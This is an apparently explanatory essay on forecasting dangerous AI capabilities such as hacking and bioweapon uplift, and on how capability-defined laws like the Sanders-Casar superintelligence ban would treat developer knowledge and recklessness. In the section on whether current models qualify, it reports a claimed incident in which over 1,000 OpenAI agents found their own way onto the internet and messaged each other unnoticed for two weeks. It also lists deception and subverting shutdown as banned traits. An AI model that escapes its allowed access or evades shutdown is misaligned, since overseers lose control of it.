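Other results in the report show how much a forecast like this can miss. OpenAI's two forecasts did not cover a simulated bar exam, on which GPT-3.5, the previous model, scored in the bottom 10% and GPT-4 scored in the top 10%. They also did not cover a set of 45 hard programming problems from the website LeetCode, of which GPT-3.5 solved none and GPT-4 solved three.

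The trend reversed on a task called Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge if a bet was worth making when a good bet happened to lose or a bad one happened to win. Models had been getting worse at it as they grew, so extending the trend would have predicted a very poor score for GPT-4, but GPT-4 did better than the smaller models. OpenAI gives this as an example of a capability that remains hard to predict.

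Forecasting from small pre-trained models was also easier in 2023 because post-training mattered less. On multiple-choice exam questions, GPT-4 did equally well on average before and after post-training.

OpenAI said it planned to register forecasts "across various capabilities before large model training begins", and hoped other developers would adopt the same goal. Marin, another developer, later registered a forecast, but it was for loss rather than a capability.

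### A warning without a number

In December 2025 OpenAI made a looser prediction about its models' hacking ability. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text, GPT-5 scored 27% in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI expected upcoming models to "continue on this trajectory" and was planning "as though each new model could reach 'high' levels of cybersecurity capability".

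OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which tracks capabilities that could cause severe harm, sets a "High" threshold and a "Critical" threshold above it. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit, without human help, unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

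Nobody can score the December statement as a forecast, because it gave no probability, date or test result. It can't have been a straight-line projection of scores on the capture-the-flag exercise, since continuing to gain 49 points every three months would have taken the score past 100% by early January. But its general direction was right. By August 2026 OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High and was developing a stronger model called Astra.

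On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level. Staff had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of tests and on the advice of experts. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every agentic use of the model, including in training. OpenAI had been prepared in a general way for the High level for eight months, but it reached its conclusion about Critical by testing a model that already existed.

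### When company policies call for forecasts and tests

A company's safety policy could require a forecast before each run. Anthropic's policy once required something close to that. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), staff had to test a model thoroughly once it was "notably more capable" than the last one they had tested thoroughly. There were two triggers:

- The model had gained at least a factor of four in "effective compute". This measure counts improvements in method as well as extra arithmetic, so a model that performs as if it had four times the training compute has gained a factor of four.
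- Six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated.

As part of the testing, Anthropic staff had to make "informal forecasts" of how likely further training and elicitation were to raise the test results before the next round. Anthropic acknowledged that forecasting this was an open research problem and aimed to improve the forecasts until it could rely on them to judge risk.

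These forecasts started from a model that staff had just tested, so they covered only the gap between two rounds of testing, not a whole training run. Forecasts over that gap could still be useful in a steady series of models, because a fourfold step is about as far ahead as Snell and colleagues could predict that scores would rise above chance, even on their best tests.

Anthropic changed the policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had promised in the original version to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. To keep that promise, it needed some idea of when a model would reach that level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, relies on Risk Reports instead of fixed safety levels. The company publishes these reports every three to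 six months.

A Risk Report covers released models and certain models in internal use. It must include test results, safeguards, an assessment of the remaining risk and plans for further monitoring, but it doesn't have to include an equivalent of the informal forecasts in version 2.2. Anthropic must also publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. If it uses a model only internally, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of deciding that the model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

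Version 3.4 still involves some prediction. One of its thresholds concerns AI that automates AI research, and Anthropic can treat it as met if staff "observe or expect" progress at double the normal rate and automation is a plausible cause. But this expectation is about the overall pace of progress, not what a particular run will produce.

The policy's four capability thresholds concern known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. None is specifically about hacking, whereas OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for cyber offence. So even if two developers each forecast every capability listed in their own policy, only one might have forecast the ability covered by the invented statute.

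### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to organisations that would use it to secure important software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the model with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. In one test, the models tried to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into exploits, programs that use a flaw to take control. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits.

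A second test used about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded each crash on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third step once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached the fifth step, complete control of the program, on ten separate targets.

Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to do this. Carlini and colleagues attribute the ability to general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently, which also made the model better at fixing flaws. If that is right, it is evidence against purpose. It is much weaker evidence against knowledge or recklessness, because a developer can foresee an ability without training for it. A head of research who knows that better programmers tend to be better at writing exploits can expect some improvement, but it is difficult to predict how much.

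According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, early signs in training suggested that it would probably have very strong general capabilities. Staff were worried enough that, for the first time, they held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before using it widely inside the company. They began using an early version on 24 February, and later tests revealed the leap in hacking ability.

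A company's public statements while it develops a model may be a poor guide to what its staff expect of that model. In March, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. This was true, but staff already had an early version of its successor. A prosecutor would learn more from internal messages about the successor than from that statement.

#### How far ahead of the trend

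Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index, using a version of the method behind Epoch's general index. Most measure how well a model exploits security flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the linear trend of earlier models since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend.

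Nobody recorded this line as a forecast, but it shows roughly how far off a forecaster relying on it would have been. Someone extending it would have expected a model as good as Mythos Preview in about November 2026, but the model arrived in April of that year. The confidence interval for the expected date runs from July 2026 to May 2027.

Much of the gain appeared late. Testers had access to two versions of the model. The early one was very close to GPT-5.5, and the April version was much stronger. The difference was less visible on some benchmarks because both models were near the maximum score. If the invented company tested only an early version, it could substantially underestimate the finished model's capabilities.

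Epoch AI concludes that the advance in exploiting flaws was clear but the practical advance in finding them was not. Newly recorded serious flaws across 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's programme offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had paid for the search. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and reported four that were not real.

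The invented statute forbids a complete break-in, which requires both skills. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks, in a field that was already improving rapidly. On Cooling Tower, one of the institute's simulated networks, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, while every other model had failed all ten. The older models' results would have given a forecaster little to work with. Zero successes in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate as high as 26%, so those results could not show how far the models were from succeeding.

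#### Was it a surprise?

Anthropic's own index, which includes private benchmarks, also shows the model above the earlier trend. The company calculated that its recent rate of progress was 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on where it split the data. Anthropic warns that few benchmarks are hard enough to measure the model precisely, and that the faster rate may not continue.

In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz argues that the model did not break the trend if you account for the time that had passed and developers' renewed ability to build larger models, though he considers that renewed ability itself a break in trend. If he is right, knowing the model's planned size gave a better basis for prediction than knowing only the release dates of earlier models, and only Anthropic's staff would have known the size.

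### Expert panels

Outside experts have also recorded predictions about dangerous abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters on how language models might help people make biological weapons. One set of forecasts concerned the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to troubleshoot laboratory experiments. Most participants expected AI to outperform the best of five teams of virologists on this test after 2030.

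By April 2025, within months of the survey, OpenAI's o3 had matched a group of top-performing virologists on the test. The institute thinks AI had probably also reached a second capability in the survey, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats. Most of the experts had thought the capabilities in the survey would probably arrive between 2030 and 2040.

An error of at least five years is very large, but the panelists were biologists, biosecurity specialists and generalists who did not have a developer's internal test results or training plans. The study is therefore weak evidence about what an AI company's own staff would have predicted.

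Participants also estimated the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team on the virology test. The experts could be right about how much this capability would raise the risk and still be badly wrong about when AI would reach it.

#### A case of expecting too much

Forecasters made the opposite mistake about a laboratory experiment. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates the use of AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus of a type that laboratories commonly use. Active Site randomly assigned the novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and several AI models from mid-2025. It had arranged for some of the models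 to have the safeguards that would have blocked biological questions removed.

Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete all three tasks. Thirty were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The median forecasts were:

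| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

About five people succeeded in one group and about four in the other, too few for the experiment to detect a small benefit from AI. The true success rate for novices with AI could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 2% to 13%. Even the top of that range is well below the overall forecast of 27%, and all three sets of forecasters wrongly expected AI to help. The virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, made the least accurate forecast.

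The participants later revised their predictions, expecting 7% of novices with AI to succeed if the experiment were repeated in 2026 and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. They disagreed widely about the chance that people would cause a large outbreak in 2028. A quarter of them put it at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more.

The virology test measures which questions a model can answer, while the experiment measured what beginners could do in a laboratory with a model's help. An expert panel's errors could help either side, depending on the wording of a statute. A ban on models that match expert virologists on a test would have covered o3, years before most of the panel expected a model to reach that level. A ban on models that greatly raise beginners' success in the laboratory would apparently not have covered the models in the experiment, although forecasters had expected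 those models to more than double beginners' success.

### What these records would prove in court

Suppose the head of research received a memo in February with the forecast from the earlier example, a score of 38% with a standard error of 15 points. If she read and believed it, the prosecutor can show that she knew the model had about a one-in-five chance of crossing the 50% line. This is far from practical certainty, so the memo alone would not prove knowledge.

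Her reply could change that. If she said the team's forecasts were always 20 points too low, her own estimate was effectively 58%, and the chance of crossing the line was about 70%. If she said the method had never worked on break-in tasks and she gave it no weight, the memo would be much weaker evidence. The prosecutor needs evidence of what she believed as well as what her forecasters told her.

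Colleagues may disagree about what a model can do. When Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four gave it a 50% chance of being able to do so after three more months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these figures would fall if it discussed the question with the participants. If one person were prosecuted, a colleague's alarming answer would be weak evidence unless the defendant knew about it.

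A statement like OpenAI's in December 2025 is harder to interpret. The prosecution could argue that nobody plans for every new model to reach a high level of hacking ability without seeing a real chance that one will. The defence could answer that companies often prepare for unlikely events, and that "as though" describes a precaution, not a belief. The statement is good evidence that OpenAI had considered the possibility, but it gives no probability, so it doesn't show how likely anyone thought it was.

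The date of a forecast or warning matters as much as its wording. OpenAI's August 2026 statement about Astra, or the early signs that Anthropic's staff saw while training Mythos Preview, could help prove what people knew when they continued developing a model. To prove a charge about starting the training run, a prosecutor would need earlier evidence, such as the informal forecasts that Anthropic's policy used to require.

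Expert panels' forecasts could help a defendant, at least for a time. In early 2025, a developer charged with building a model that matched expert virologists could have argued that most specialists expected no such model before 2031. After o3's result in April, that argument would have been much weaker for the next developer. It would also fail for a defendant whose own company had test results that the panel never saw.

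Past surprises spread awareness in a similar way. Before April 2026, a head of research could point to Opus 4.6, which almost never managed to write a working exploit. After Anthropic published its account of Mythos Preview, anyone who read it knew that general training could greatly improve a model's hacking ability, even if the training wasn't aimed at hacking. But a head of research could not tell from the account whether her own model, trained on different data with less compute, would reach the statutory threshold.

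A company could make this kind of evidence more precise by keeping a record of its forecasts. Suppose the invented company had predicted 20 times that a model would stay below some capability threshold, and had been wrong three times, a failure rate of 15%. With only 20 cases, the long-run rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%, and those cases might have involved abilities much easier to forecast than breaking into networks. If the head of research had read the record, it would prove that she knew such a forecast could be wrong, but not that she thought this one was. A court would still have to decide whether that general awareness is enough for recklessness.

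## Laws and bills that define an AI offence by capability

A forecast or an internal memo could prove different things depending on the capability the offence specifies, the acts it forbids and the level of fault it requires. The forbidden act also determines whether a court looks at what the developer thought before the training run or after the tests.

One of the broadest attempts so far to define an AI offence by capability is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026. Congress has not passed it, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027. Casar wants the next Congress to take up a narrower bill on AI that builds better AI.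 He has pointed to S. 5493 when asked how such a ban would work, so the narrower bill may reuse its wording.

### Two definitions of superintelligence

The Sanders bill defines a system as superintelligent if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*).

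An earlier version set a lower threshold. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, published on 3 September, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI released its Astra model on the same day, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence. People generally use that term for AI that equals human reasoning, and "superintelligence" for AI that surpasses it. If Brockman was right, Astra arguably met the summary's definition on the day the sponsors announced it, but it would not necessarily meet a definition that requires a system to do better than humans.

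The summary also covered any system that someone could "easily" modify to reach the human level. Under that wording, the head of research in the invented case would have to consider her own company's plans for post-training and also foresee what other people could easily do with the finished weights.

The definition based on disempowering humanity poses a different problem for forecasters. The methods that accurately predicted test scores all started from the scores of earlier or smaller models. Testers can measure abilities that might contribute to a takeover, such as hacking, but they can't repeatedly stage a takeover to measure how often it succeeds. A developer's forecast would be a judgement about how those abilities combine, and an expert witness would have no track record to check it against.

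### Six precursor characteristics

The bill also bans systems that fall short of superintelligence but have a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Del Schlangen, writing in the magazine Reason in November 2026, quotes the definition as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, followed by a list of six. Schlangen and Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) between them describe five:

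- the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development
- the ability to hack into computers
- the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- the capacity to deceive humans
- the capacity to modify its own functions.

In their announcement on 3 September, the sponsors also mentioned "subverting shutdown commands" as a dangerous ability that the ban would reach.

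A system needs only one of these traits to fall under the ban. Several are close to things that developers already test for, so they are easier to forecast than superintelligence. However, these descriptions have no pass mark, unlike the invented statute, which set one at success on 50% of a fixed set of expert tasks. Even if the head of research knew for certain that her model would score 38% on break-in tasks, she would still have to work out whether that score meant it had the ability to hack into computers. Deception is even harder to define, since almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie if a user asks for one.

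A court might read "could lead to" as a separate element of the offence. The prosecutor would then have to prove that the trait could lead to superintelligence, and perhaps that the defendant was at fault about that too. If the court instead treated every listed trait as one that could lead to superintelligence, proof of a listed trait would be enough.

### Developing a system and possessing one

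According to Schlangen, the ban would cover developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of the listed traits, and deployment would include use inside a company as well as release. These four acts happen at different times, so the people involved have different evidence about the model.

| Conduct | When it happens | Evidence available about the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Developing | From the start of the work until the model is finished | Forecasts at first, then tests of partly trained versions |
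| Possessing | For as long as someone keeps the model | Tests of the finished model |
| Funding | When an investor commits or pays the money | Whatever the developer tells the investor |
| Deploying | From first use, inside or outside the company | Tests of the finished model, and then experience of using it |

If the law bans possessing a model with a given capability, the prosecutor doesn't have to prove that anyone predicted the capability before training. Once the head of research has read the July test logs, she knows what the model can do, and the company continues to possess it every day it keeps the weights.

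A possession offence, however, applies only once the model exists. By July, a thief or a careless employee could already have copied it. If the legislature wants to stop people from making such a model, punishing them for keeping it works only as a deterrent, because a company may hesitate to spend heavily on a model that it might have to destroy.

Such an offence also needs to give companies a lawful way to report and deal with a banned system. Sanders and Casar's summary proposes that a new federal agency supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. But a company that reports its July result to the agency admits that it possesses a banned system. Unless the law gives it time to report and protects it while it does, its lawyers may advise it to delete the model quietly or avoid running the test. Safety researchers would also need protection,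 since they can't study a dangerous model without access to one.

A ban on possessing a model with a given capability also covers people who did not train it. Someone who downloads a model with public weights possesses it, and a cloud company that stores the weights for a customer may possess it too. These people may not know what the model can do, although they might be able to find out from published test results. The ban could also make it illegal for a company to keep a model that it built lawfully before the law took effect.

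An offence that covers internal use can apply before a model is released. One limited to public release would not have applied to anything Anthropic's staff did with Claude Mythos Preview in the six weeks before the company announced it.

### Penalties and fault

The maximum sentence of 20 years would apply "in some cases", according to Cappelletti. Companies could also face the "corporate death penalty", a common name for forced dissolution, according to the sponsors' summary. The sponsors describe the prison term as similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. That comparison holds for the scale of the possible harm but is weaker for fault, because people build nuclear weapons deliberately, while Anthropic says Mythos Preview's hacking ability was a by-product.

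Schlangen reports that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. This is probably the bill's most important choice for the head of research, whose February memo gave the model about a 21% chance of crossing the line. On that evidence, a law limited to intentional violations would probably not cover her, but one that includes recklessness might. It also matters whether the fault requirement applies to the trait itself or only to the act of developing a system.

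According to the summary, the penalties also apply to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the bans. This matters because the government would presumably rather stop a training run than prosecute the developer afterwards. But American courts generally require intent for an attempt, even when recklessness is enough for the completed crime. Unless Congress clearly changed that rule, a developer whom the police stopped halfway through a run could have a better defence than one who finished it.

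Roll Call reports that the bill would also have the new department require companies to submit plans before they develop a system and get final approval before they deploy it publicly. If those plans had to include the abilities the company expected, they would be dated evidence of the belief that a prosecutor has to prove. They could also help the defence, because a head of research who had disclosed a 21% risk and heard no objection could argue that she was justified in taking it.

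### The separate pause

The bill also contains a ban defined by compute. According to Stan, it would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, the same figure the EU uses for its presumption. The pause would end once the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

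The hypothetical company plans a run of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. During the pause, that run would break the law on its first day, whatever the model could do, and the head of research could have calculated this in February with one multiplication. According to the sponsors' summary, the penalties apply to "the pauses and prohibitions" alike. So while the pause lasted, a prosecutor investigating a large run would rarely have reason to argue about capability.

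The capability ban would matter mainly for large runs after the pause ended, models that already existed, and runs below the limit. A company that trained a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would use about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the limit. If that model could break into networks, perhaps because the company had trained it on the outputs of a stronger one, only the capability ban would cover it. Developers also have the least warning in such cases, because the size of the run gives no sign of danger.

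### Whether current models already qualify

Schlangen mainly objects that the bill would outlaw AI that leading companies have already built. The argument relies on the sponsors' statements, when they announced the bill, that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both descriptions match traits listed in the bill. Schlangen also objects that the bill targets what systems could do instead of harm they have done, and that it uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once without defining it.

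Considerable evidence supports the claim about research. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's report that by August 2026 AI systems were completing 26% of the company's internal AI research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Anthropic wrote in its stock-market listing documents that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed that threshold.

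A defence lawyer could still argue that automating "the process" of research means automating all of it, and 26% is far from all. Schlangen concedes that it is open to debate whether AI that doubles the pace of progress "greatly" accelerates research. But this defence gets weaker every month, and it would not help a company whose model can also hack.

If Schlangen is right, these traits are almost no problem to forecast. A head of research whose current model can already break into networks has little reason to doubt that a larger successor, trained in much the same way, will be able to do it too. Fault would be easy to prove, but only because the law had banned nearly every frontier model. A higher threshold, such as superintelligence, would exempt today's models, but the prosecutor would then have to prove what a developer foresaw about an ability that no model had yet shown.

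The sponsors may not see the breadth as a defect, because they regard current models as evidence that companies are losing control. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, describes a July incident in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI found their own way onto the internet and exchanged tens of thousands of messages. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The announcement also lists promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay development if their safeguards fell behind, and accuses all three of failing to act on them. Casar told reporters that no other industry works by voluntary commitments based on a company's own risk tolerance.

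Sanders argued that if the industry's leaders "acknowledge they are losing control", it is irresponsible to let them build more advanced products. This sounds much like an accusation of recklessness. It is a strong argument for regulation, but in a criminal trial it would prove only a general awareness of danger, which the prosecutor would need to connect to a listed trait and a particular training run. The July incident could even help a defendant, since a company that took two weeks to discover what its agents were doing can plausibly say that it did not know.

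Some employees of AI companies support the bill, including a researcher in OpenAI's safety group and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Others who favour regulation do not. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) backed a federal AI agency and accepted that a temporary pause might be necessary, even for years, but thought a permanent, unilateral ban went too far. Marcus wrote this after the bill was announced, nearly three weeks before its sponsors introduced it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

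### California's certificate before training

California's legislature had already tried to base a law on what developers could say about a model before training it. The first version of SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to others with similar performance. It listed "hazardous capabilities", such as enabling someone to create a weapon that causes mass casualties or to cause at least $500 million in damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

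Before training, a developer had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have such a capability or come close to one, leaving a margin for safety and allowing for later modifications. If it could, it certified this to a new state agency under penalty of perjury and was exempt from most of the bill's other duties. Otherwise, the developer could still train the model, provided that it protected the model against theft, could shut it down completely, and met other safety requirements.

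This design treats a poor forecast much more leniently than a capability-defined crime would. The invented company had a 21% chance of crossing the line, so it could not rule the ability out, and the Californian bill would have required it to take a list of precautions. A developer that certified in good faith and turned out to be wrong would have remained in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements.

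The threat of prison came from the perjury clause, and perjury requires a person to state something they know to be false. A prosecutor would therefore have had to prove that, before training, the developer did not believe its own certificate, but not that it foresaw the finished model's abilities.

Critics objected that no developer could honestly give such an assurance about a model that did not exist yet. They also feared that the mention of perjury would scare off start-ups and open-source projects, despite the bill's protection for honest mistakes. Wiener later removed the certificate, and in August 2024 replaced the perjury penalty with civil ones. The version the legislature passed required developers to take reasonable care against critical harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

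### Laws that mention capability but punish something else

The EU's AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. A company that sets out to build the best model on the market is therefore aiming to meet this threshold, and can know that without a scaling law. A company slightly behind the leaders is less certain whether its model will qualify, because the threshold rises whenever a rival publishes better results.

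A company that reaches the compute threshold, or learns that it will, has two weeks to notify the European Commission. The company is allowed to build the model, but the Commission can fine it for intentionally or negligently failing to notify, assess risks or cooperate, which are all things within its control.

In the US Senate, Josh Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 has a similar structure. According to Congress Docket's summary, the bill defines superintelligence as AI that can operate autonomously over long periods, exceed human cognitive performance across domains and potentially modify itself to escape human control. Developers do not have to predict whether their model fits that definition, because their duties depend on whether training uses more than 10²⁶ operations. The invented company's run would fall below that threshold. Developers above it must submit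 their models to a federal testing programme, which checks for dangerous abilities after training. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes fines of at least $1 million a day for those who do not comply.

A third approach, in an Illinois bill, attaches fault to harm. Under SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a developer would not be liable for critical harms caused by its model if the developer had not caused them "intentionally or recklessly" and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The bill would limit liability and would not create a crime. To be reckless about a critical harm, a developer would normally have to disregard a risk of that harm itself, and by the time it happened the developer would probably have months of test results and experience of how people used the model. The Sanders and Casar bill would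 have a court judge recklessness before anyone had been hurt, and possibly before anyone had tested anything.

### Offences that turn on purpose or design

Legislators have also written narrower AI offences in which prediction hardly matters. The British government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, contains an offence aimed at AI tools for producing child sexual abuse images. It covers anyone who makes, adapts, possesses, supplies or offers to supply such a tool, and carries a maximum sentence of five years. The tool must be "made or adapted" to create those images or help create them.

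Those three words limit the offence to models made or adapted for the illegal use. A general image model might be able to produce illegal pictures with enough effort, but its developer did not make it for that. A person who fine-tunes the same model on abuse images has adapted it for that use, and knows this when choosing the training data. A court could learn a great deal about the model's purpose from the data, the instructions and the messages in which the person advertised the tool, and would not need a scaling law or benchmark.

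The offence also covers possession, which made testing difficult, as a broader ban would too. Companies and child-protection groups could not safely check whether a model would produce illegal images, because the check itself could create one. In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment to let authorised testers run these checks.

Tennessee's SB 1493, a bill for the 2026 session, is much wider. As introduced, the bill would make it a Class A felony to knowingly train an AI to encourage suicide or criminal homicide, provide emotional support through open-ended conversation, act as a companion, or pose as a licensed mental health professional, among other things. Class A is the state's most serious felony category below first-degree murder.

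Training a model *to* do something ordinarily means aiming for that result. A developer who writes thousands of sample conversations in which the model plays a devoted friend, or rewards it for keeping lonely users talking, knows what the training is for. It is less clear whether the wording covers a company that trains a general assistant to be warm and helpful, knowing that some users will turn to it for comfort. If "knowingly" covers that company, the offence depends partly on a prediction, though an easy one, since existing chatbots already provide such comfort.

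At the other extreme, hardly any developer would train a model to encourage suicide, and if a model did encourage it, its training had probably failed. A law against knowingly training a model to do this would therefore miss the cases that most worry parents, in which a company produces a harmful chatbot while trying to make a friendly one.

An offence against training a model to break into networks would likewise cover a company that bought a large collection of break-in code and rewarded its model for every successful intrusion, but not one whose model gained hacking ability as a by-product, as Mythos Preview did.

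## Could a developer know in advance that a run would cross the line?

When a model's hacking ability is a by-product of training, the prosecutor can't show that the developer aimed for it. Under a statute that requires knowledge, the prosecutor must instead prove that the developer knew the model would gain the ability. The *Model Penal Code* has a stricter test for knowledge of results than for knowledge of existing facts, so the same forecast can meet the test for facts but not the one for results.

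### Practical certainty and high probability

Under the Model Penal Code, a person knows that their conduct will cause a result if they are aware that this is "practically certain". For an existing fact, section 2.02(7) requires only that the person is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless they actually believe that it doesn't. Someone who buys a crate of phones from a stranger at a tenth of the usual price, thinking they are very probably stolen, knows in this sense that they are stolen. The code gives no percentage for either test.

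The *2020 New Jersey Revised Statutes* put both tests in one definition, with high probability for circumstances and practical certainty for results. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Recommendations for Chapter 2 of the Revised Criminal Code*, part of a proposed new code for Washington, D.C., also use practical certainty for results.

The invented company's model does not exist on 1 March, so a ban on building it would most naturally require practical certainty about what it will be able to do. If the head of research thinks there is an 85% chance that the model will be able to break into networks, she probably doesn't know this under the standard for results, though 85% might well be enough under the standard for existing facts.

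On 1 March, the training plan doesn't fully determine whether the model will be forbidden, because post-training is still undecided and identical plans with different random seeds sometimes produce models with different abilities. A prosecutor who wanted the easier test could argue that the outcome is already a fact about the plan, since the company has chosen the design, most of the data and the budget. But the same argument would apply to poisoning, where the dose is already either lethal or not when the victim drinks it, yet the code treats the death as a result.

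A legislature could settle the matter by forbidding anyone to start a run under a plan that is *likely* to produce a listed ability. Whether the plan is likely to do so is already true or false on 1 March, so awareness of a high probability would be enough. This wording would also make the crime much broader, because a developer could commit it even if the finished model was harmless.

### What the gun cases require

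A federal AI offence might not specify what the defendant must know. The leading precedent on that problem is the Supreme Court's *Staples v. United States* (1994). Police found a rifle in Staples's home that had begun as an AR-15, which fires one shot for each pull of the trigger. Someone had filed away a metal stop and fitted parts from a military M-16, and the rifle fired automatically when federal agents tested it. That made it a machine gun, which Staples had to register. He testified that it had never fired automatically while he had it.

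The trial judge told the jury that it was enough for Staples to know he had a dangerous device of a type likely to be regulated. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, holding that the government had to prove he knew the rifle had the characteristics that made it a machine gun. The statute did not mention knowledge, but the Court would not infer from this that Congress meant to imprison people for up to ten years for possessing what they thought was an ordinary gun.

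The court distinguished guns from hand grenades, whose owners can expect strict regulation. Many Americans lawfully own guns, and a gun can look ordinary while being able to fire automatically. AI models resemble guns in both respects, because training one is normally lawful and a file of weights gives no outward sign of what the model can do. A prosecutor could reply that a frontier developer who has publicly warned of catastrophe is more like a grenade owner. The maximum sentence in the Sanders and Casar bill is twice the one in *Staples*, which makes it less likely that a court would drop the knowledge requirement without clear language from Congress.

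The holding was deliberately narrow and depended on the nature of the device, what its owners could reasonably expect and the penalty. Lower courts soon disagreed about how far to extend it. According to the Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 1432*, several appeals courts applied it to silencers or short-barrelled weapons, while two others declined to extend it to certain other weapons. Courts could similarly disagree about different AI abilities.

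In *Rehaif v. United States* (2019), the Supreme Court interpreted a statute that does mention knowledge. Rehaif came to the United States on a student visa, was dismissed from his university for poor grades, and later fired two guns at a shooting range. One provision made it unlawful for a person illegally in the country to possess a gun, and another punished anyone who "knowingly" violated it. The court held that the government had to prove Rehaif knew both that he had a gun and that he was in the country illegally.

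In reaching this result, the Supreme Court presumed that Congress requires a guilty state of mind for every element that makes otherwise innocent conduct criminal. In an offence defined by capability, that element is the model's ability. The court left room for argument about statutes where "knowingly" introduces a long phrase, since it may be unclear how much of the phrase the word covers. A drafter can avoid that argument by stating what the developer must know about the model's ability.

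*Rehaif* would not help a head of research who knew exactly what her model could do but had never heard of the statute. She also doesn't need to know that Congress classifies the ability as a "precursor characteristic", because knowing the facts that make it one should be enough.

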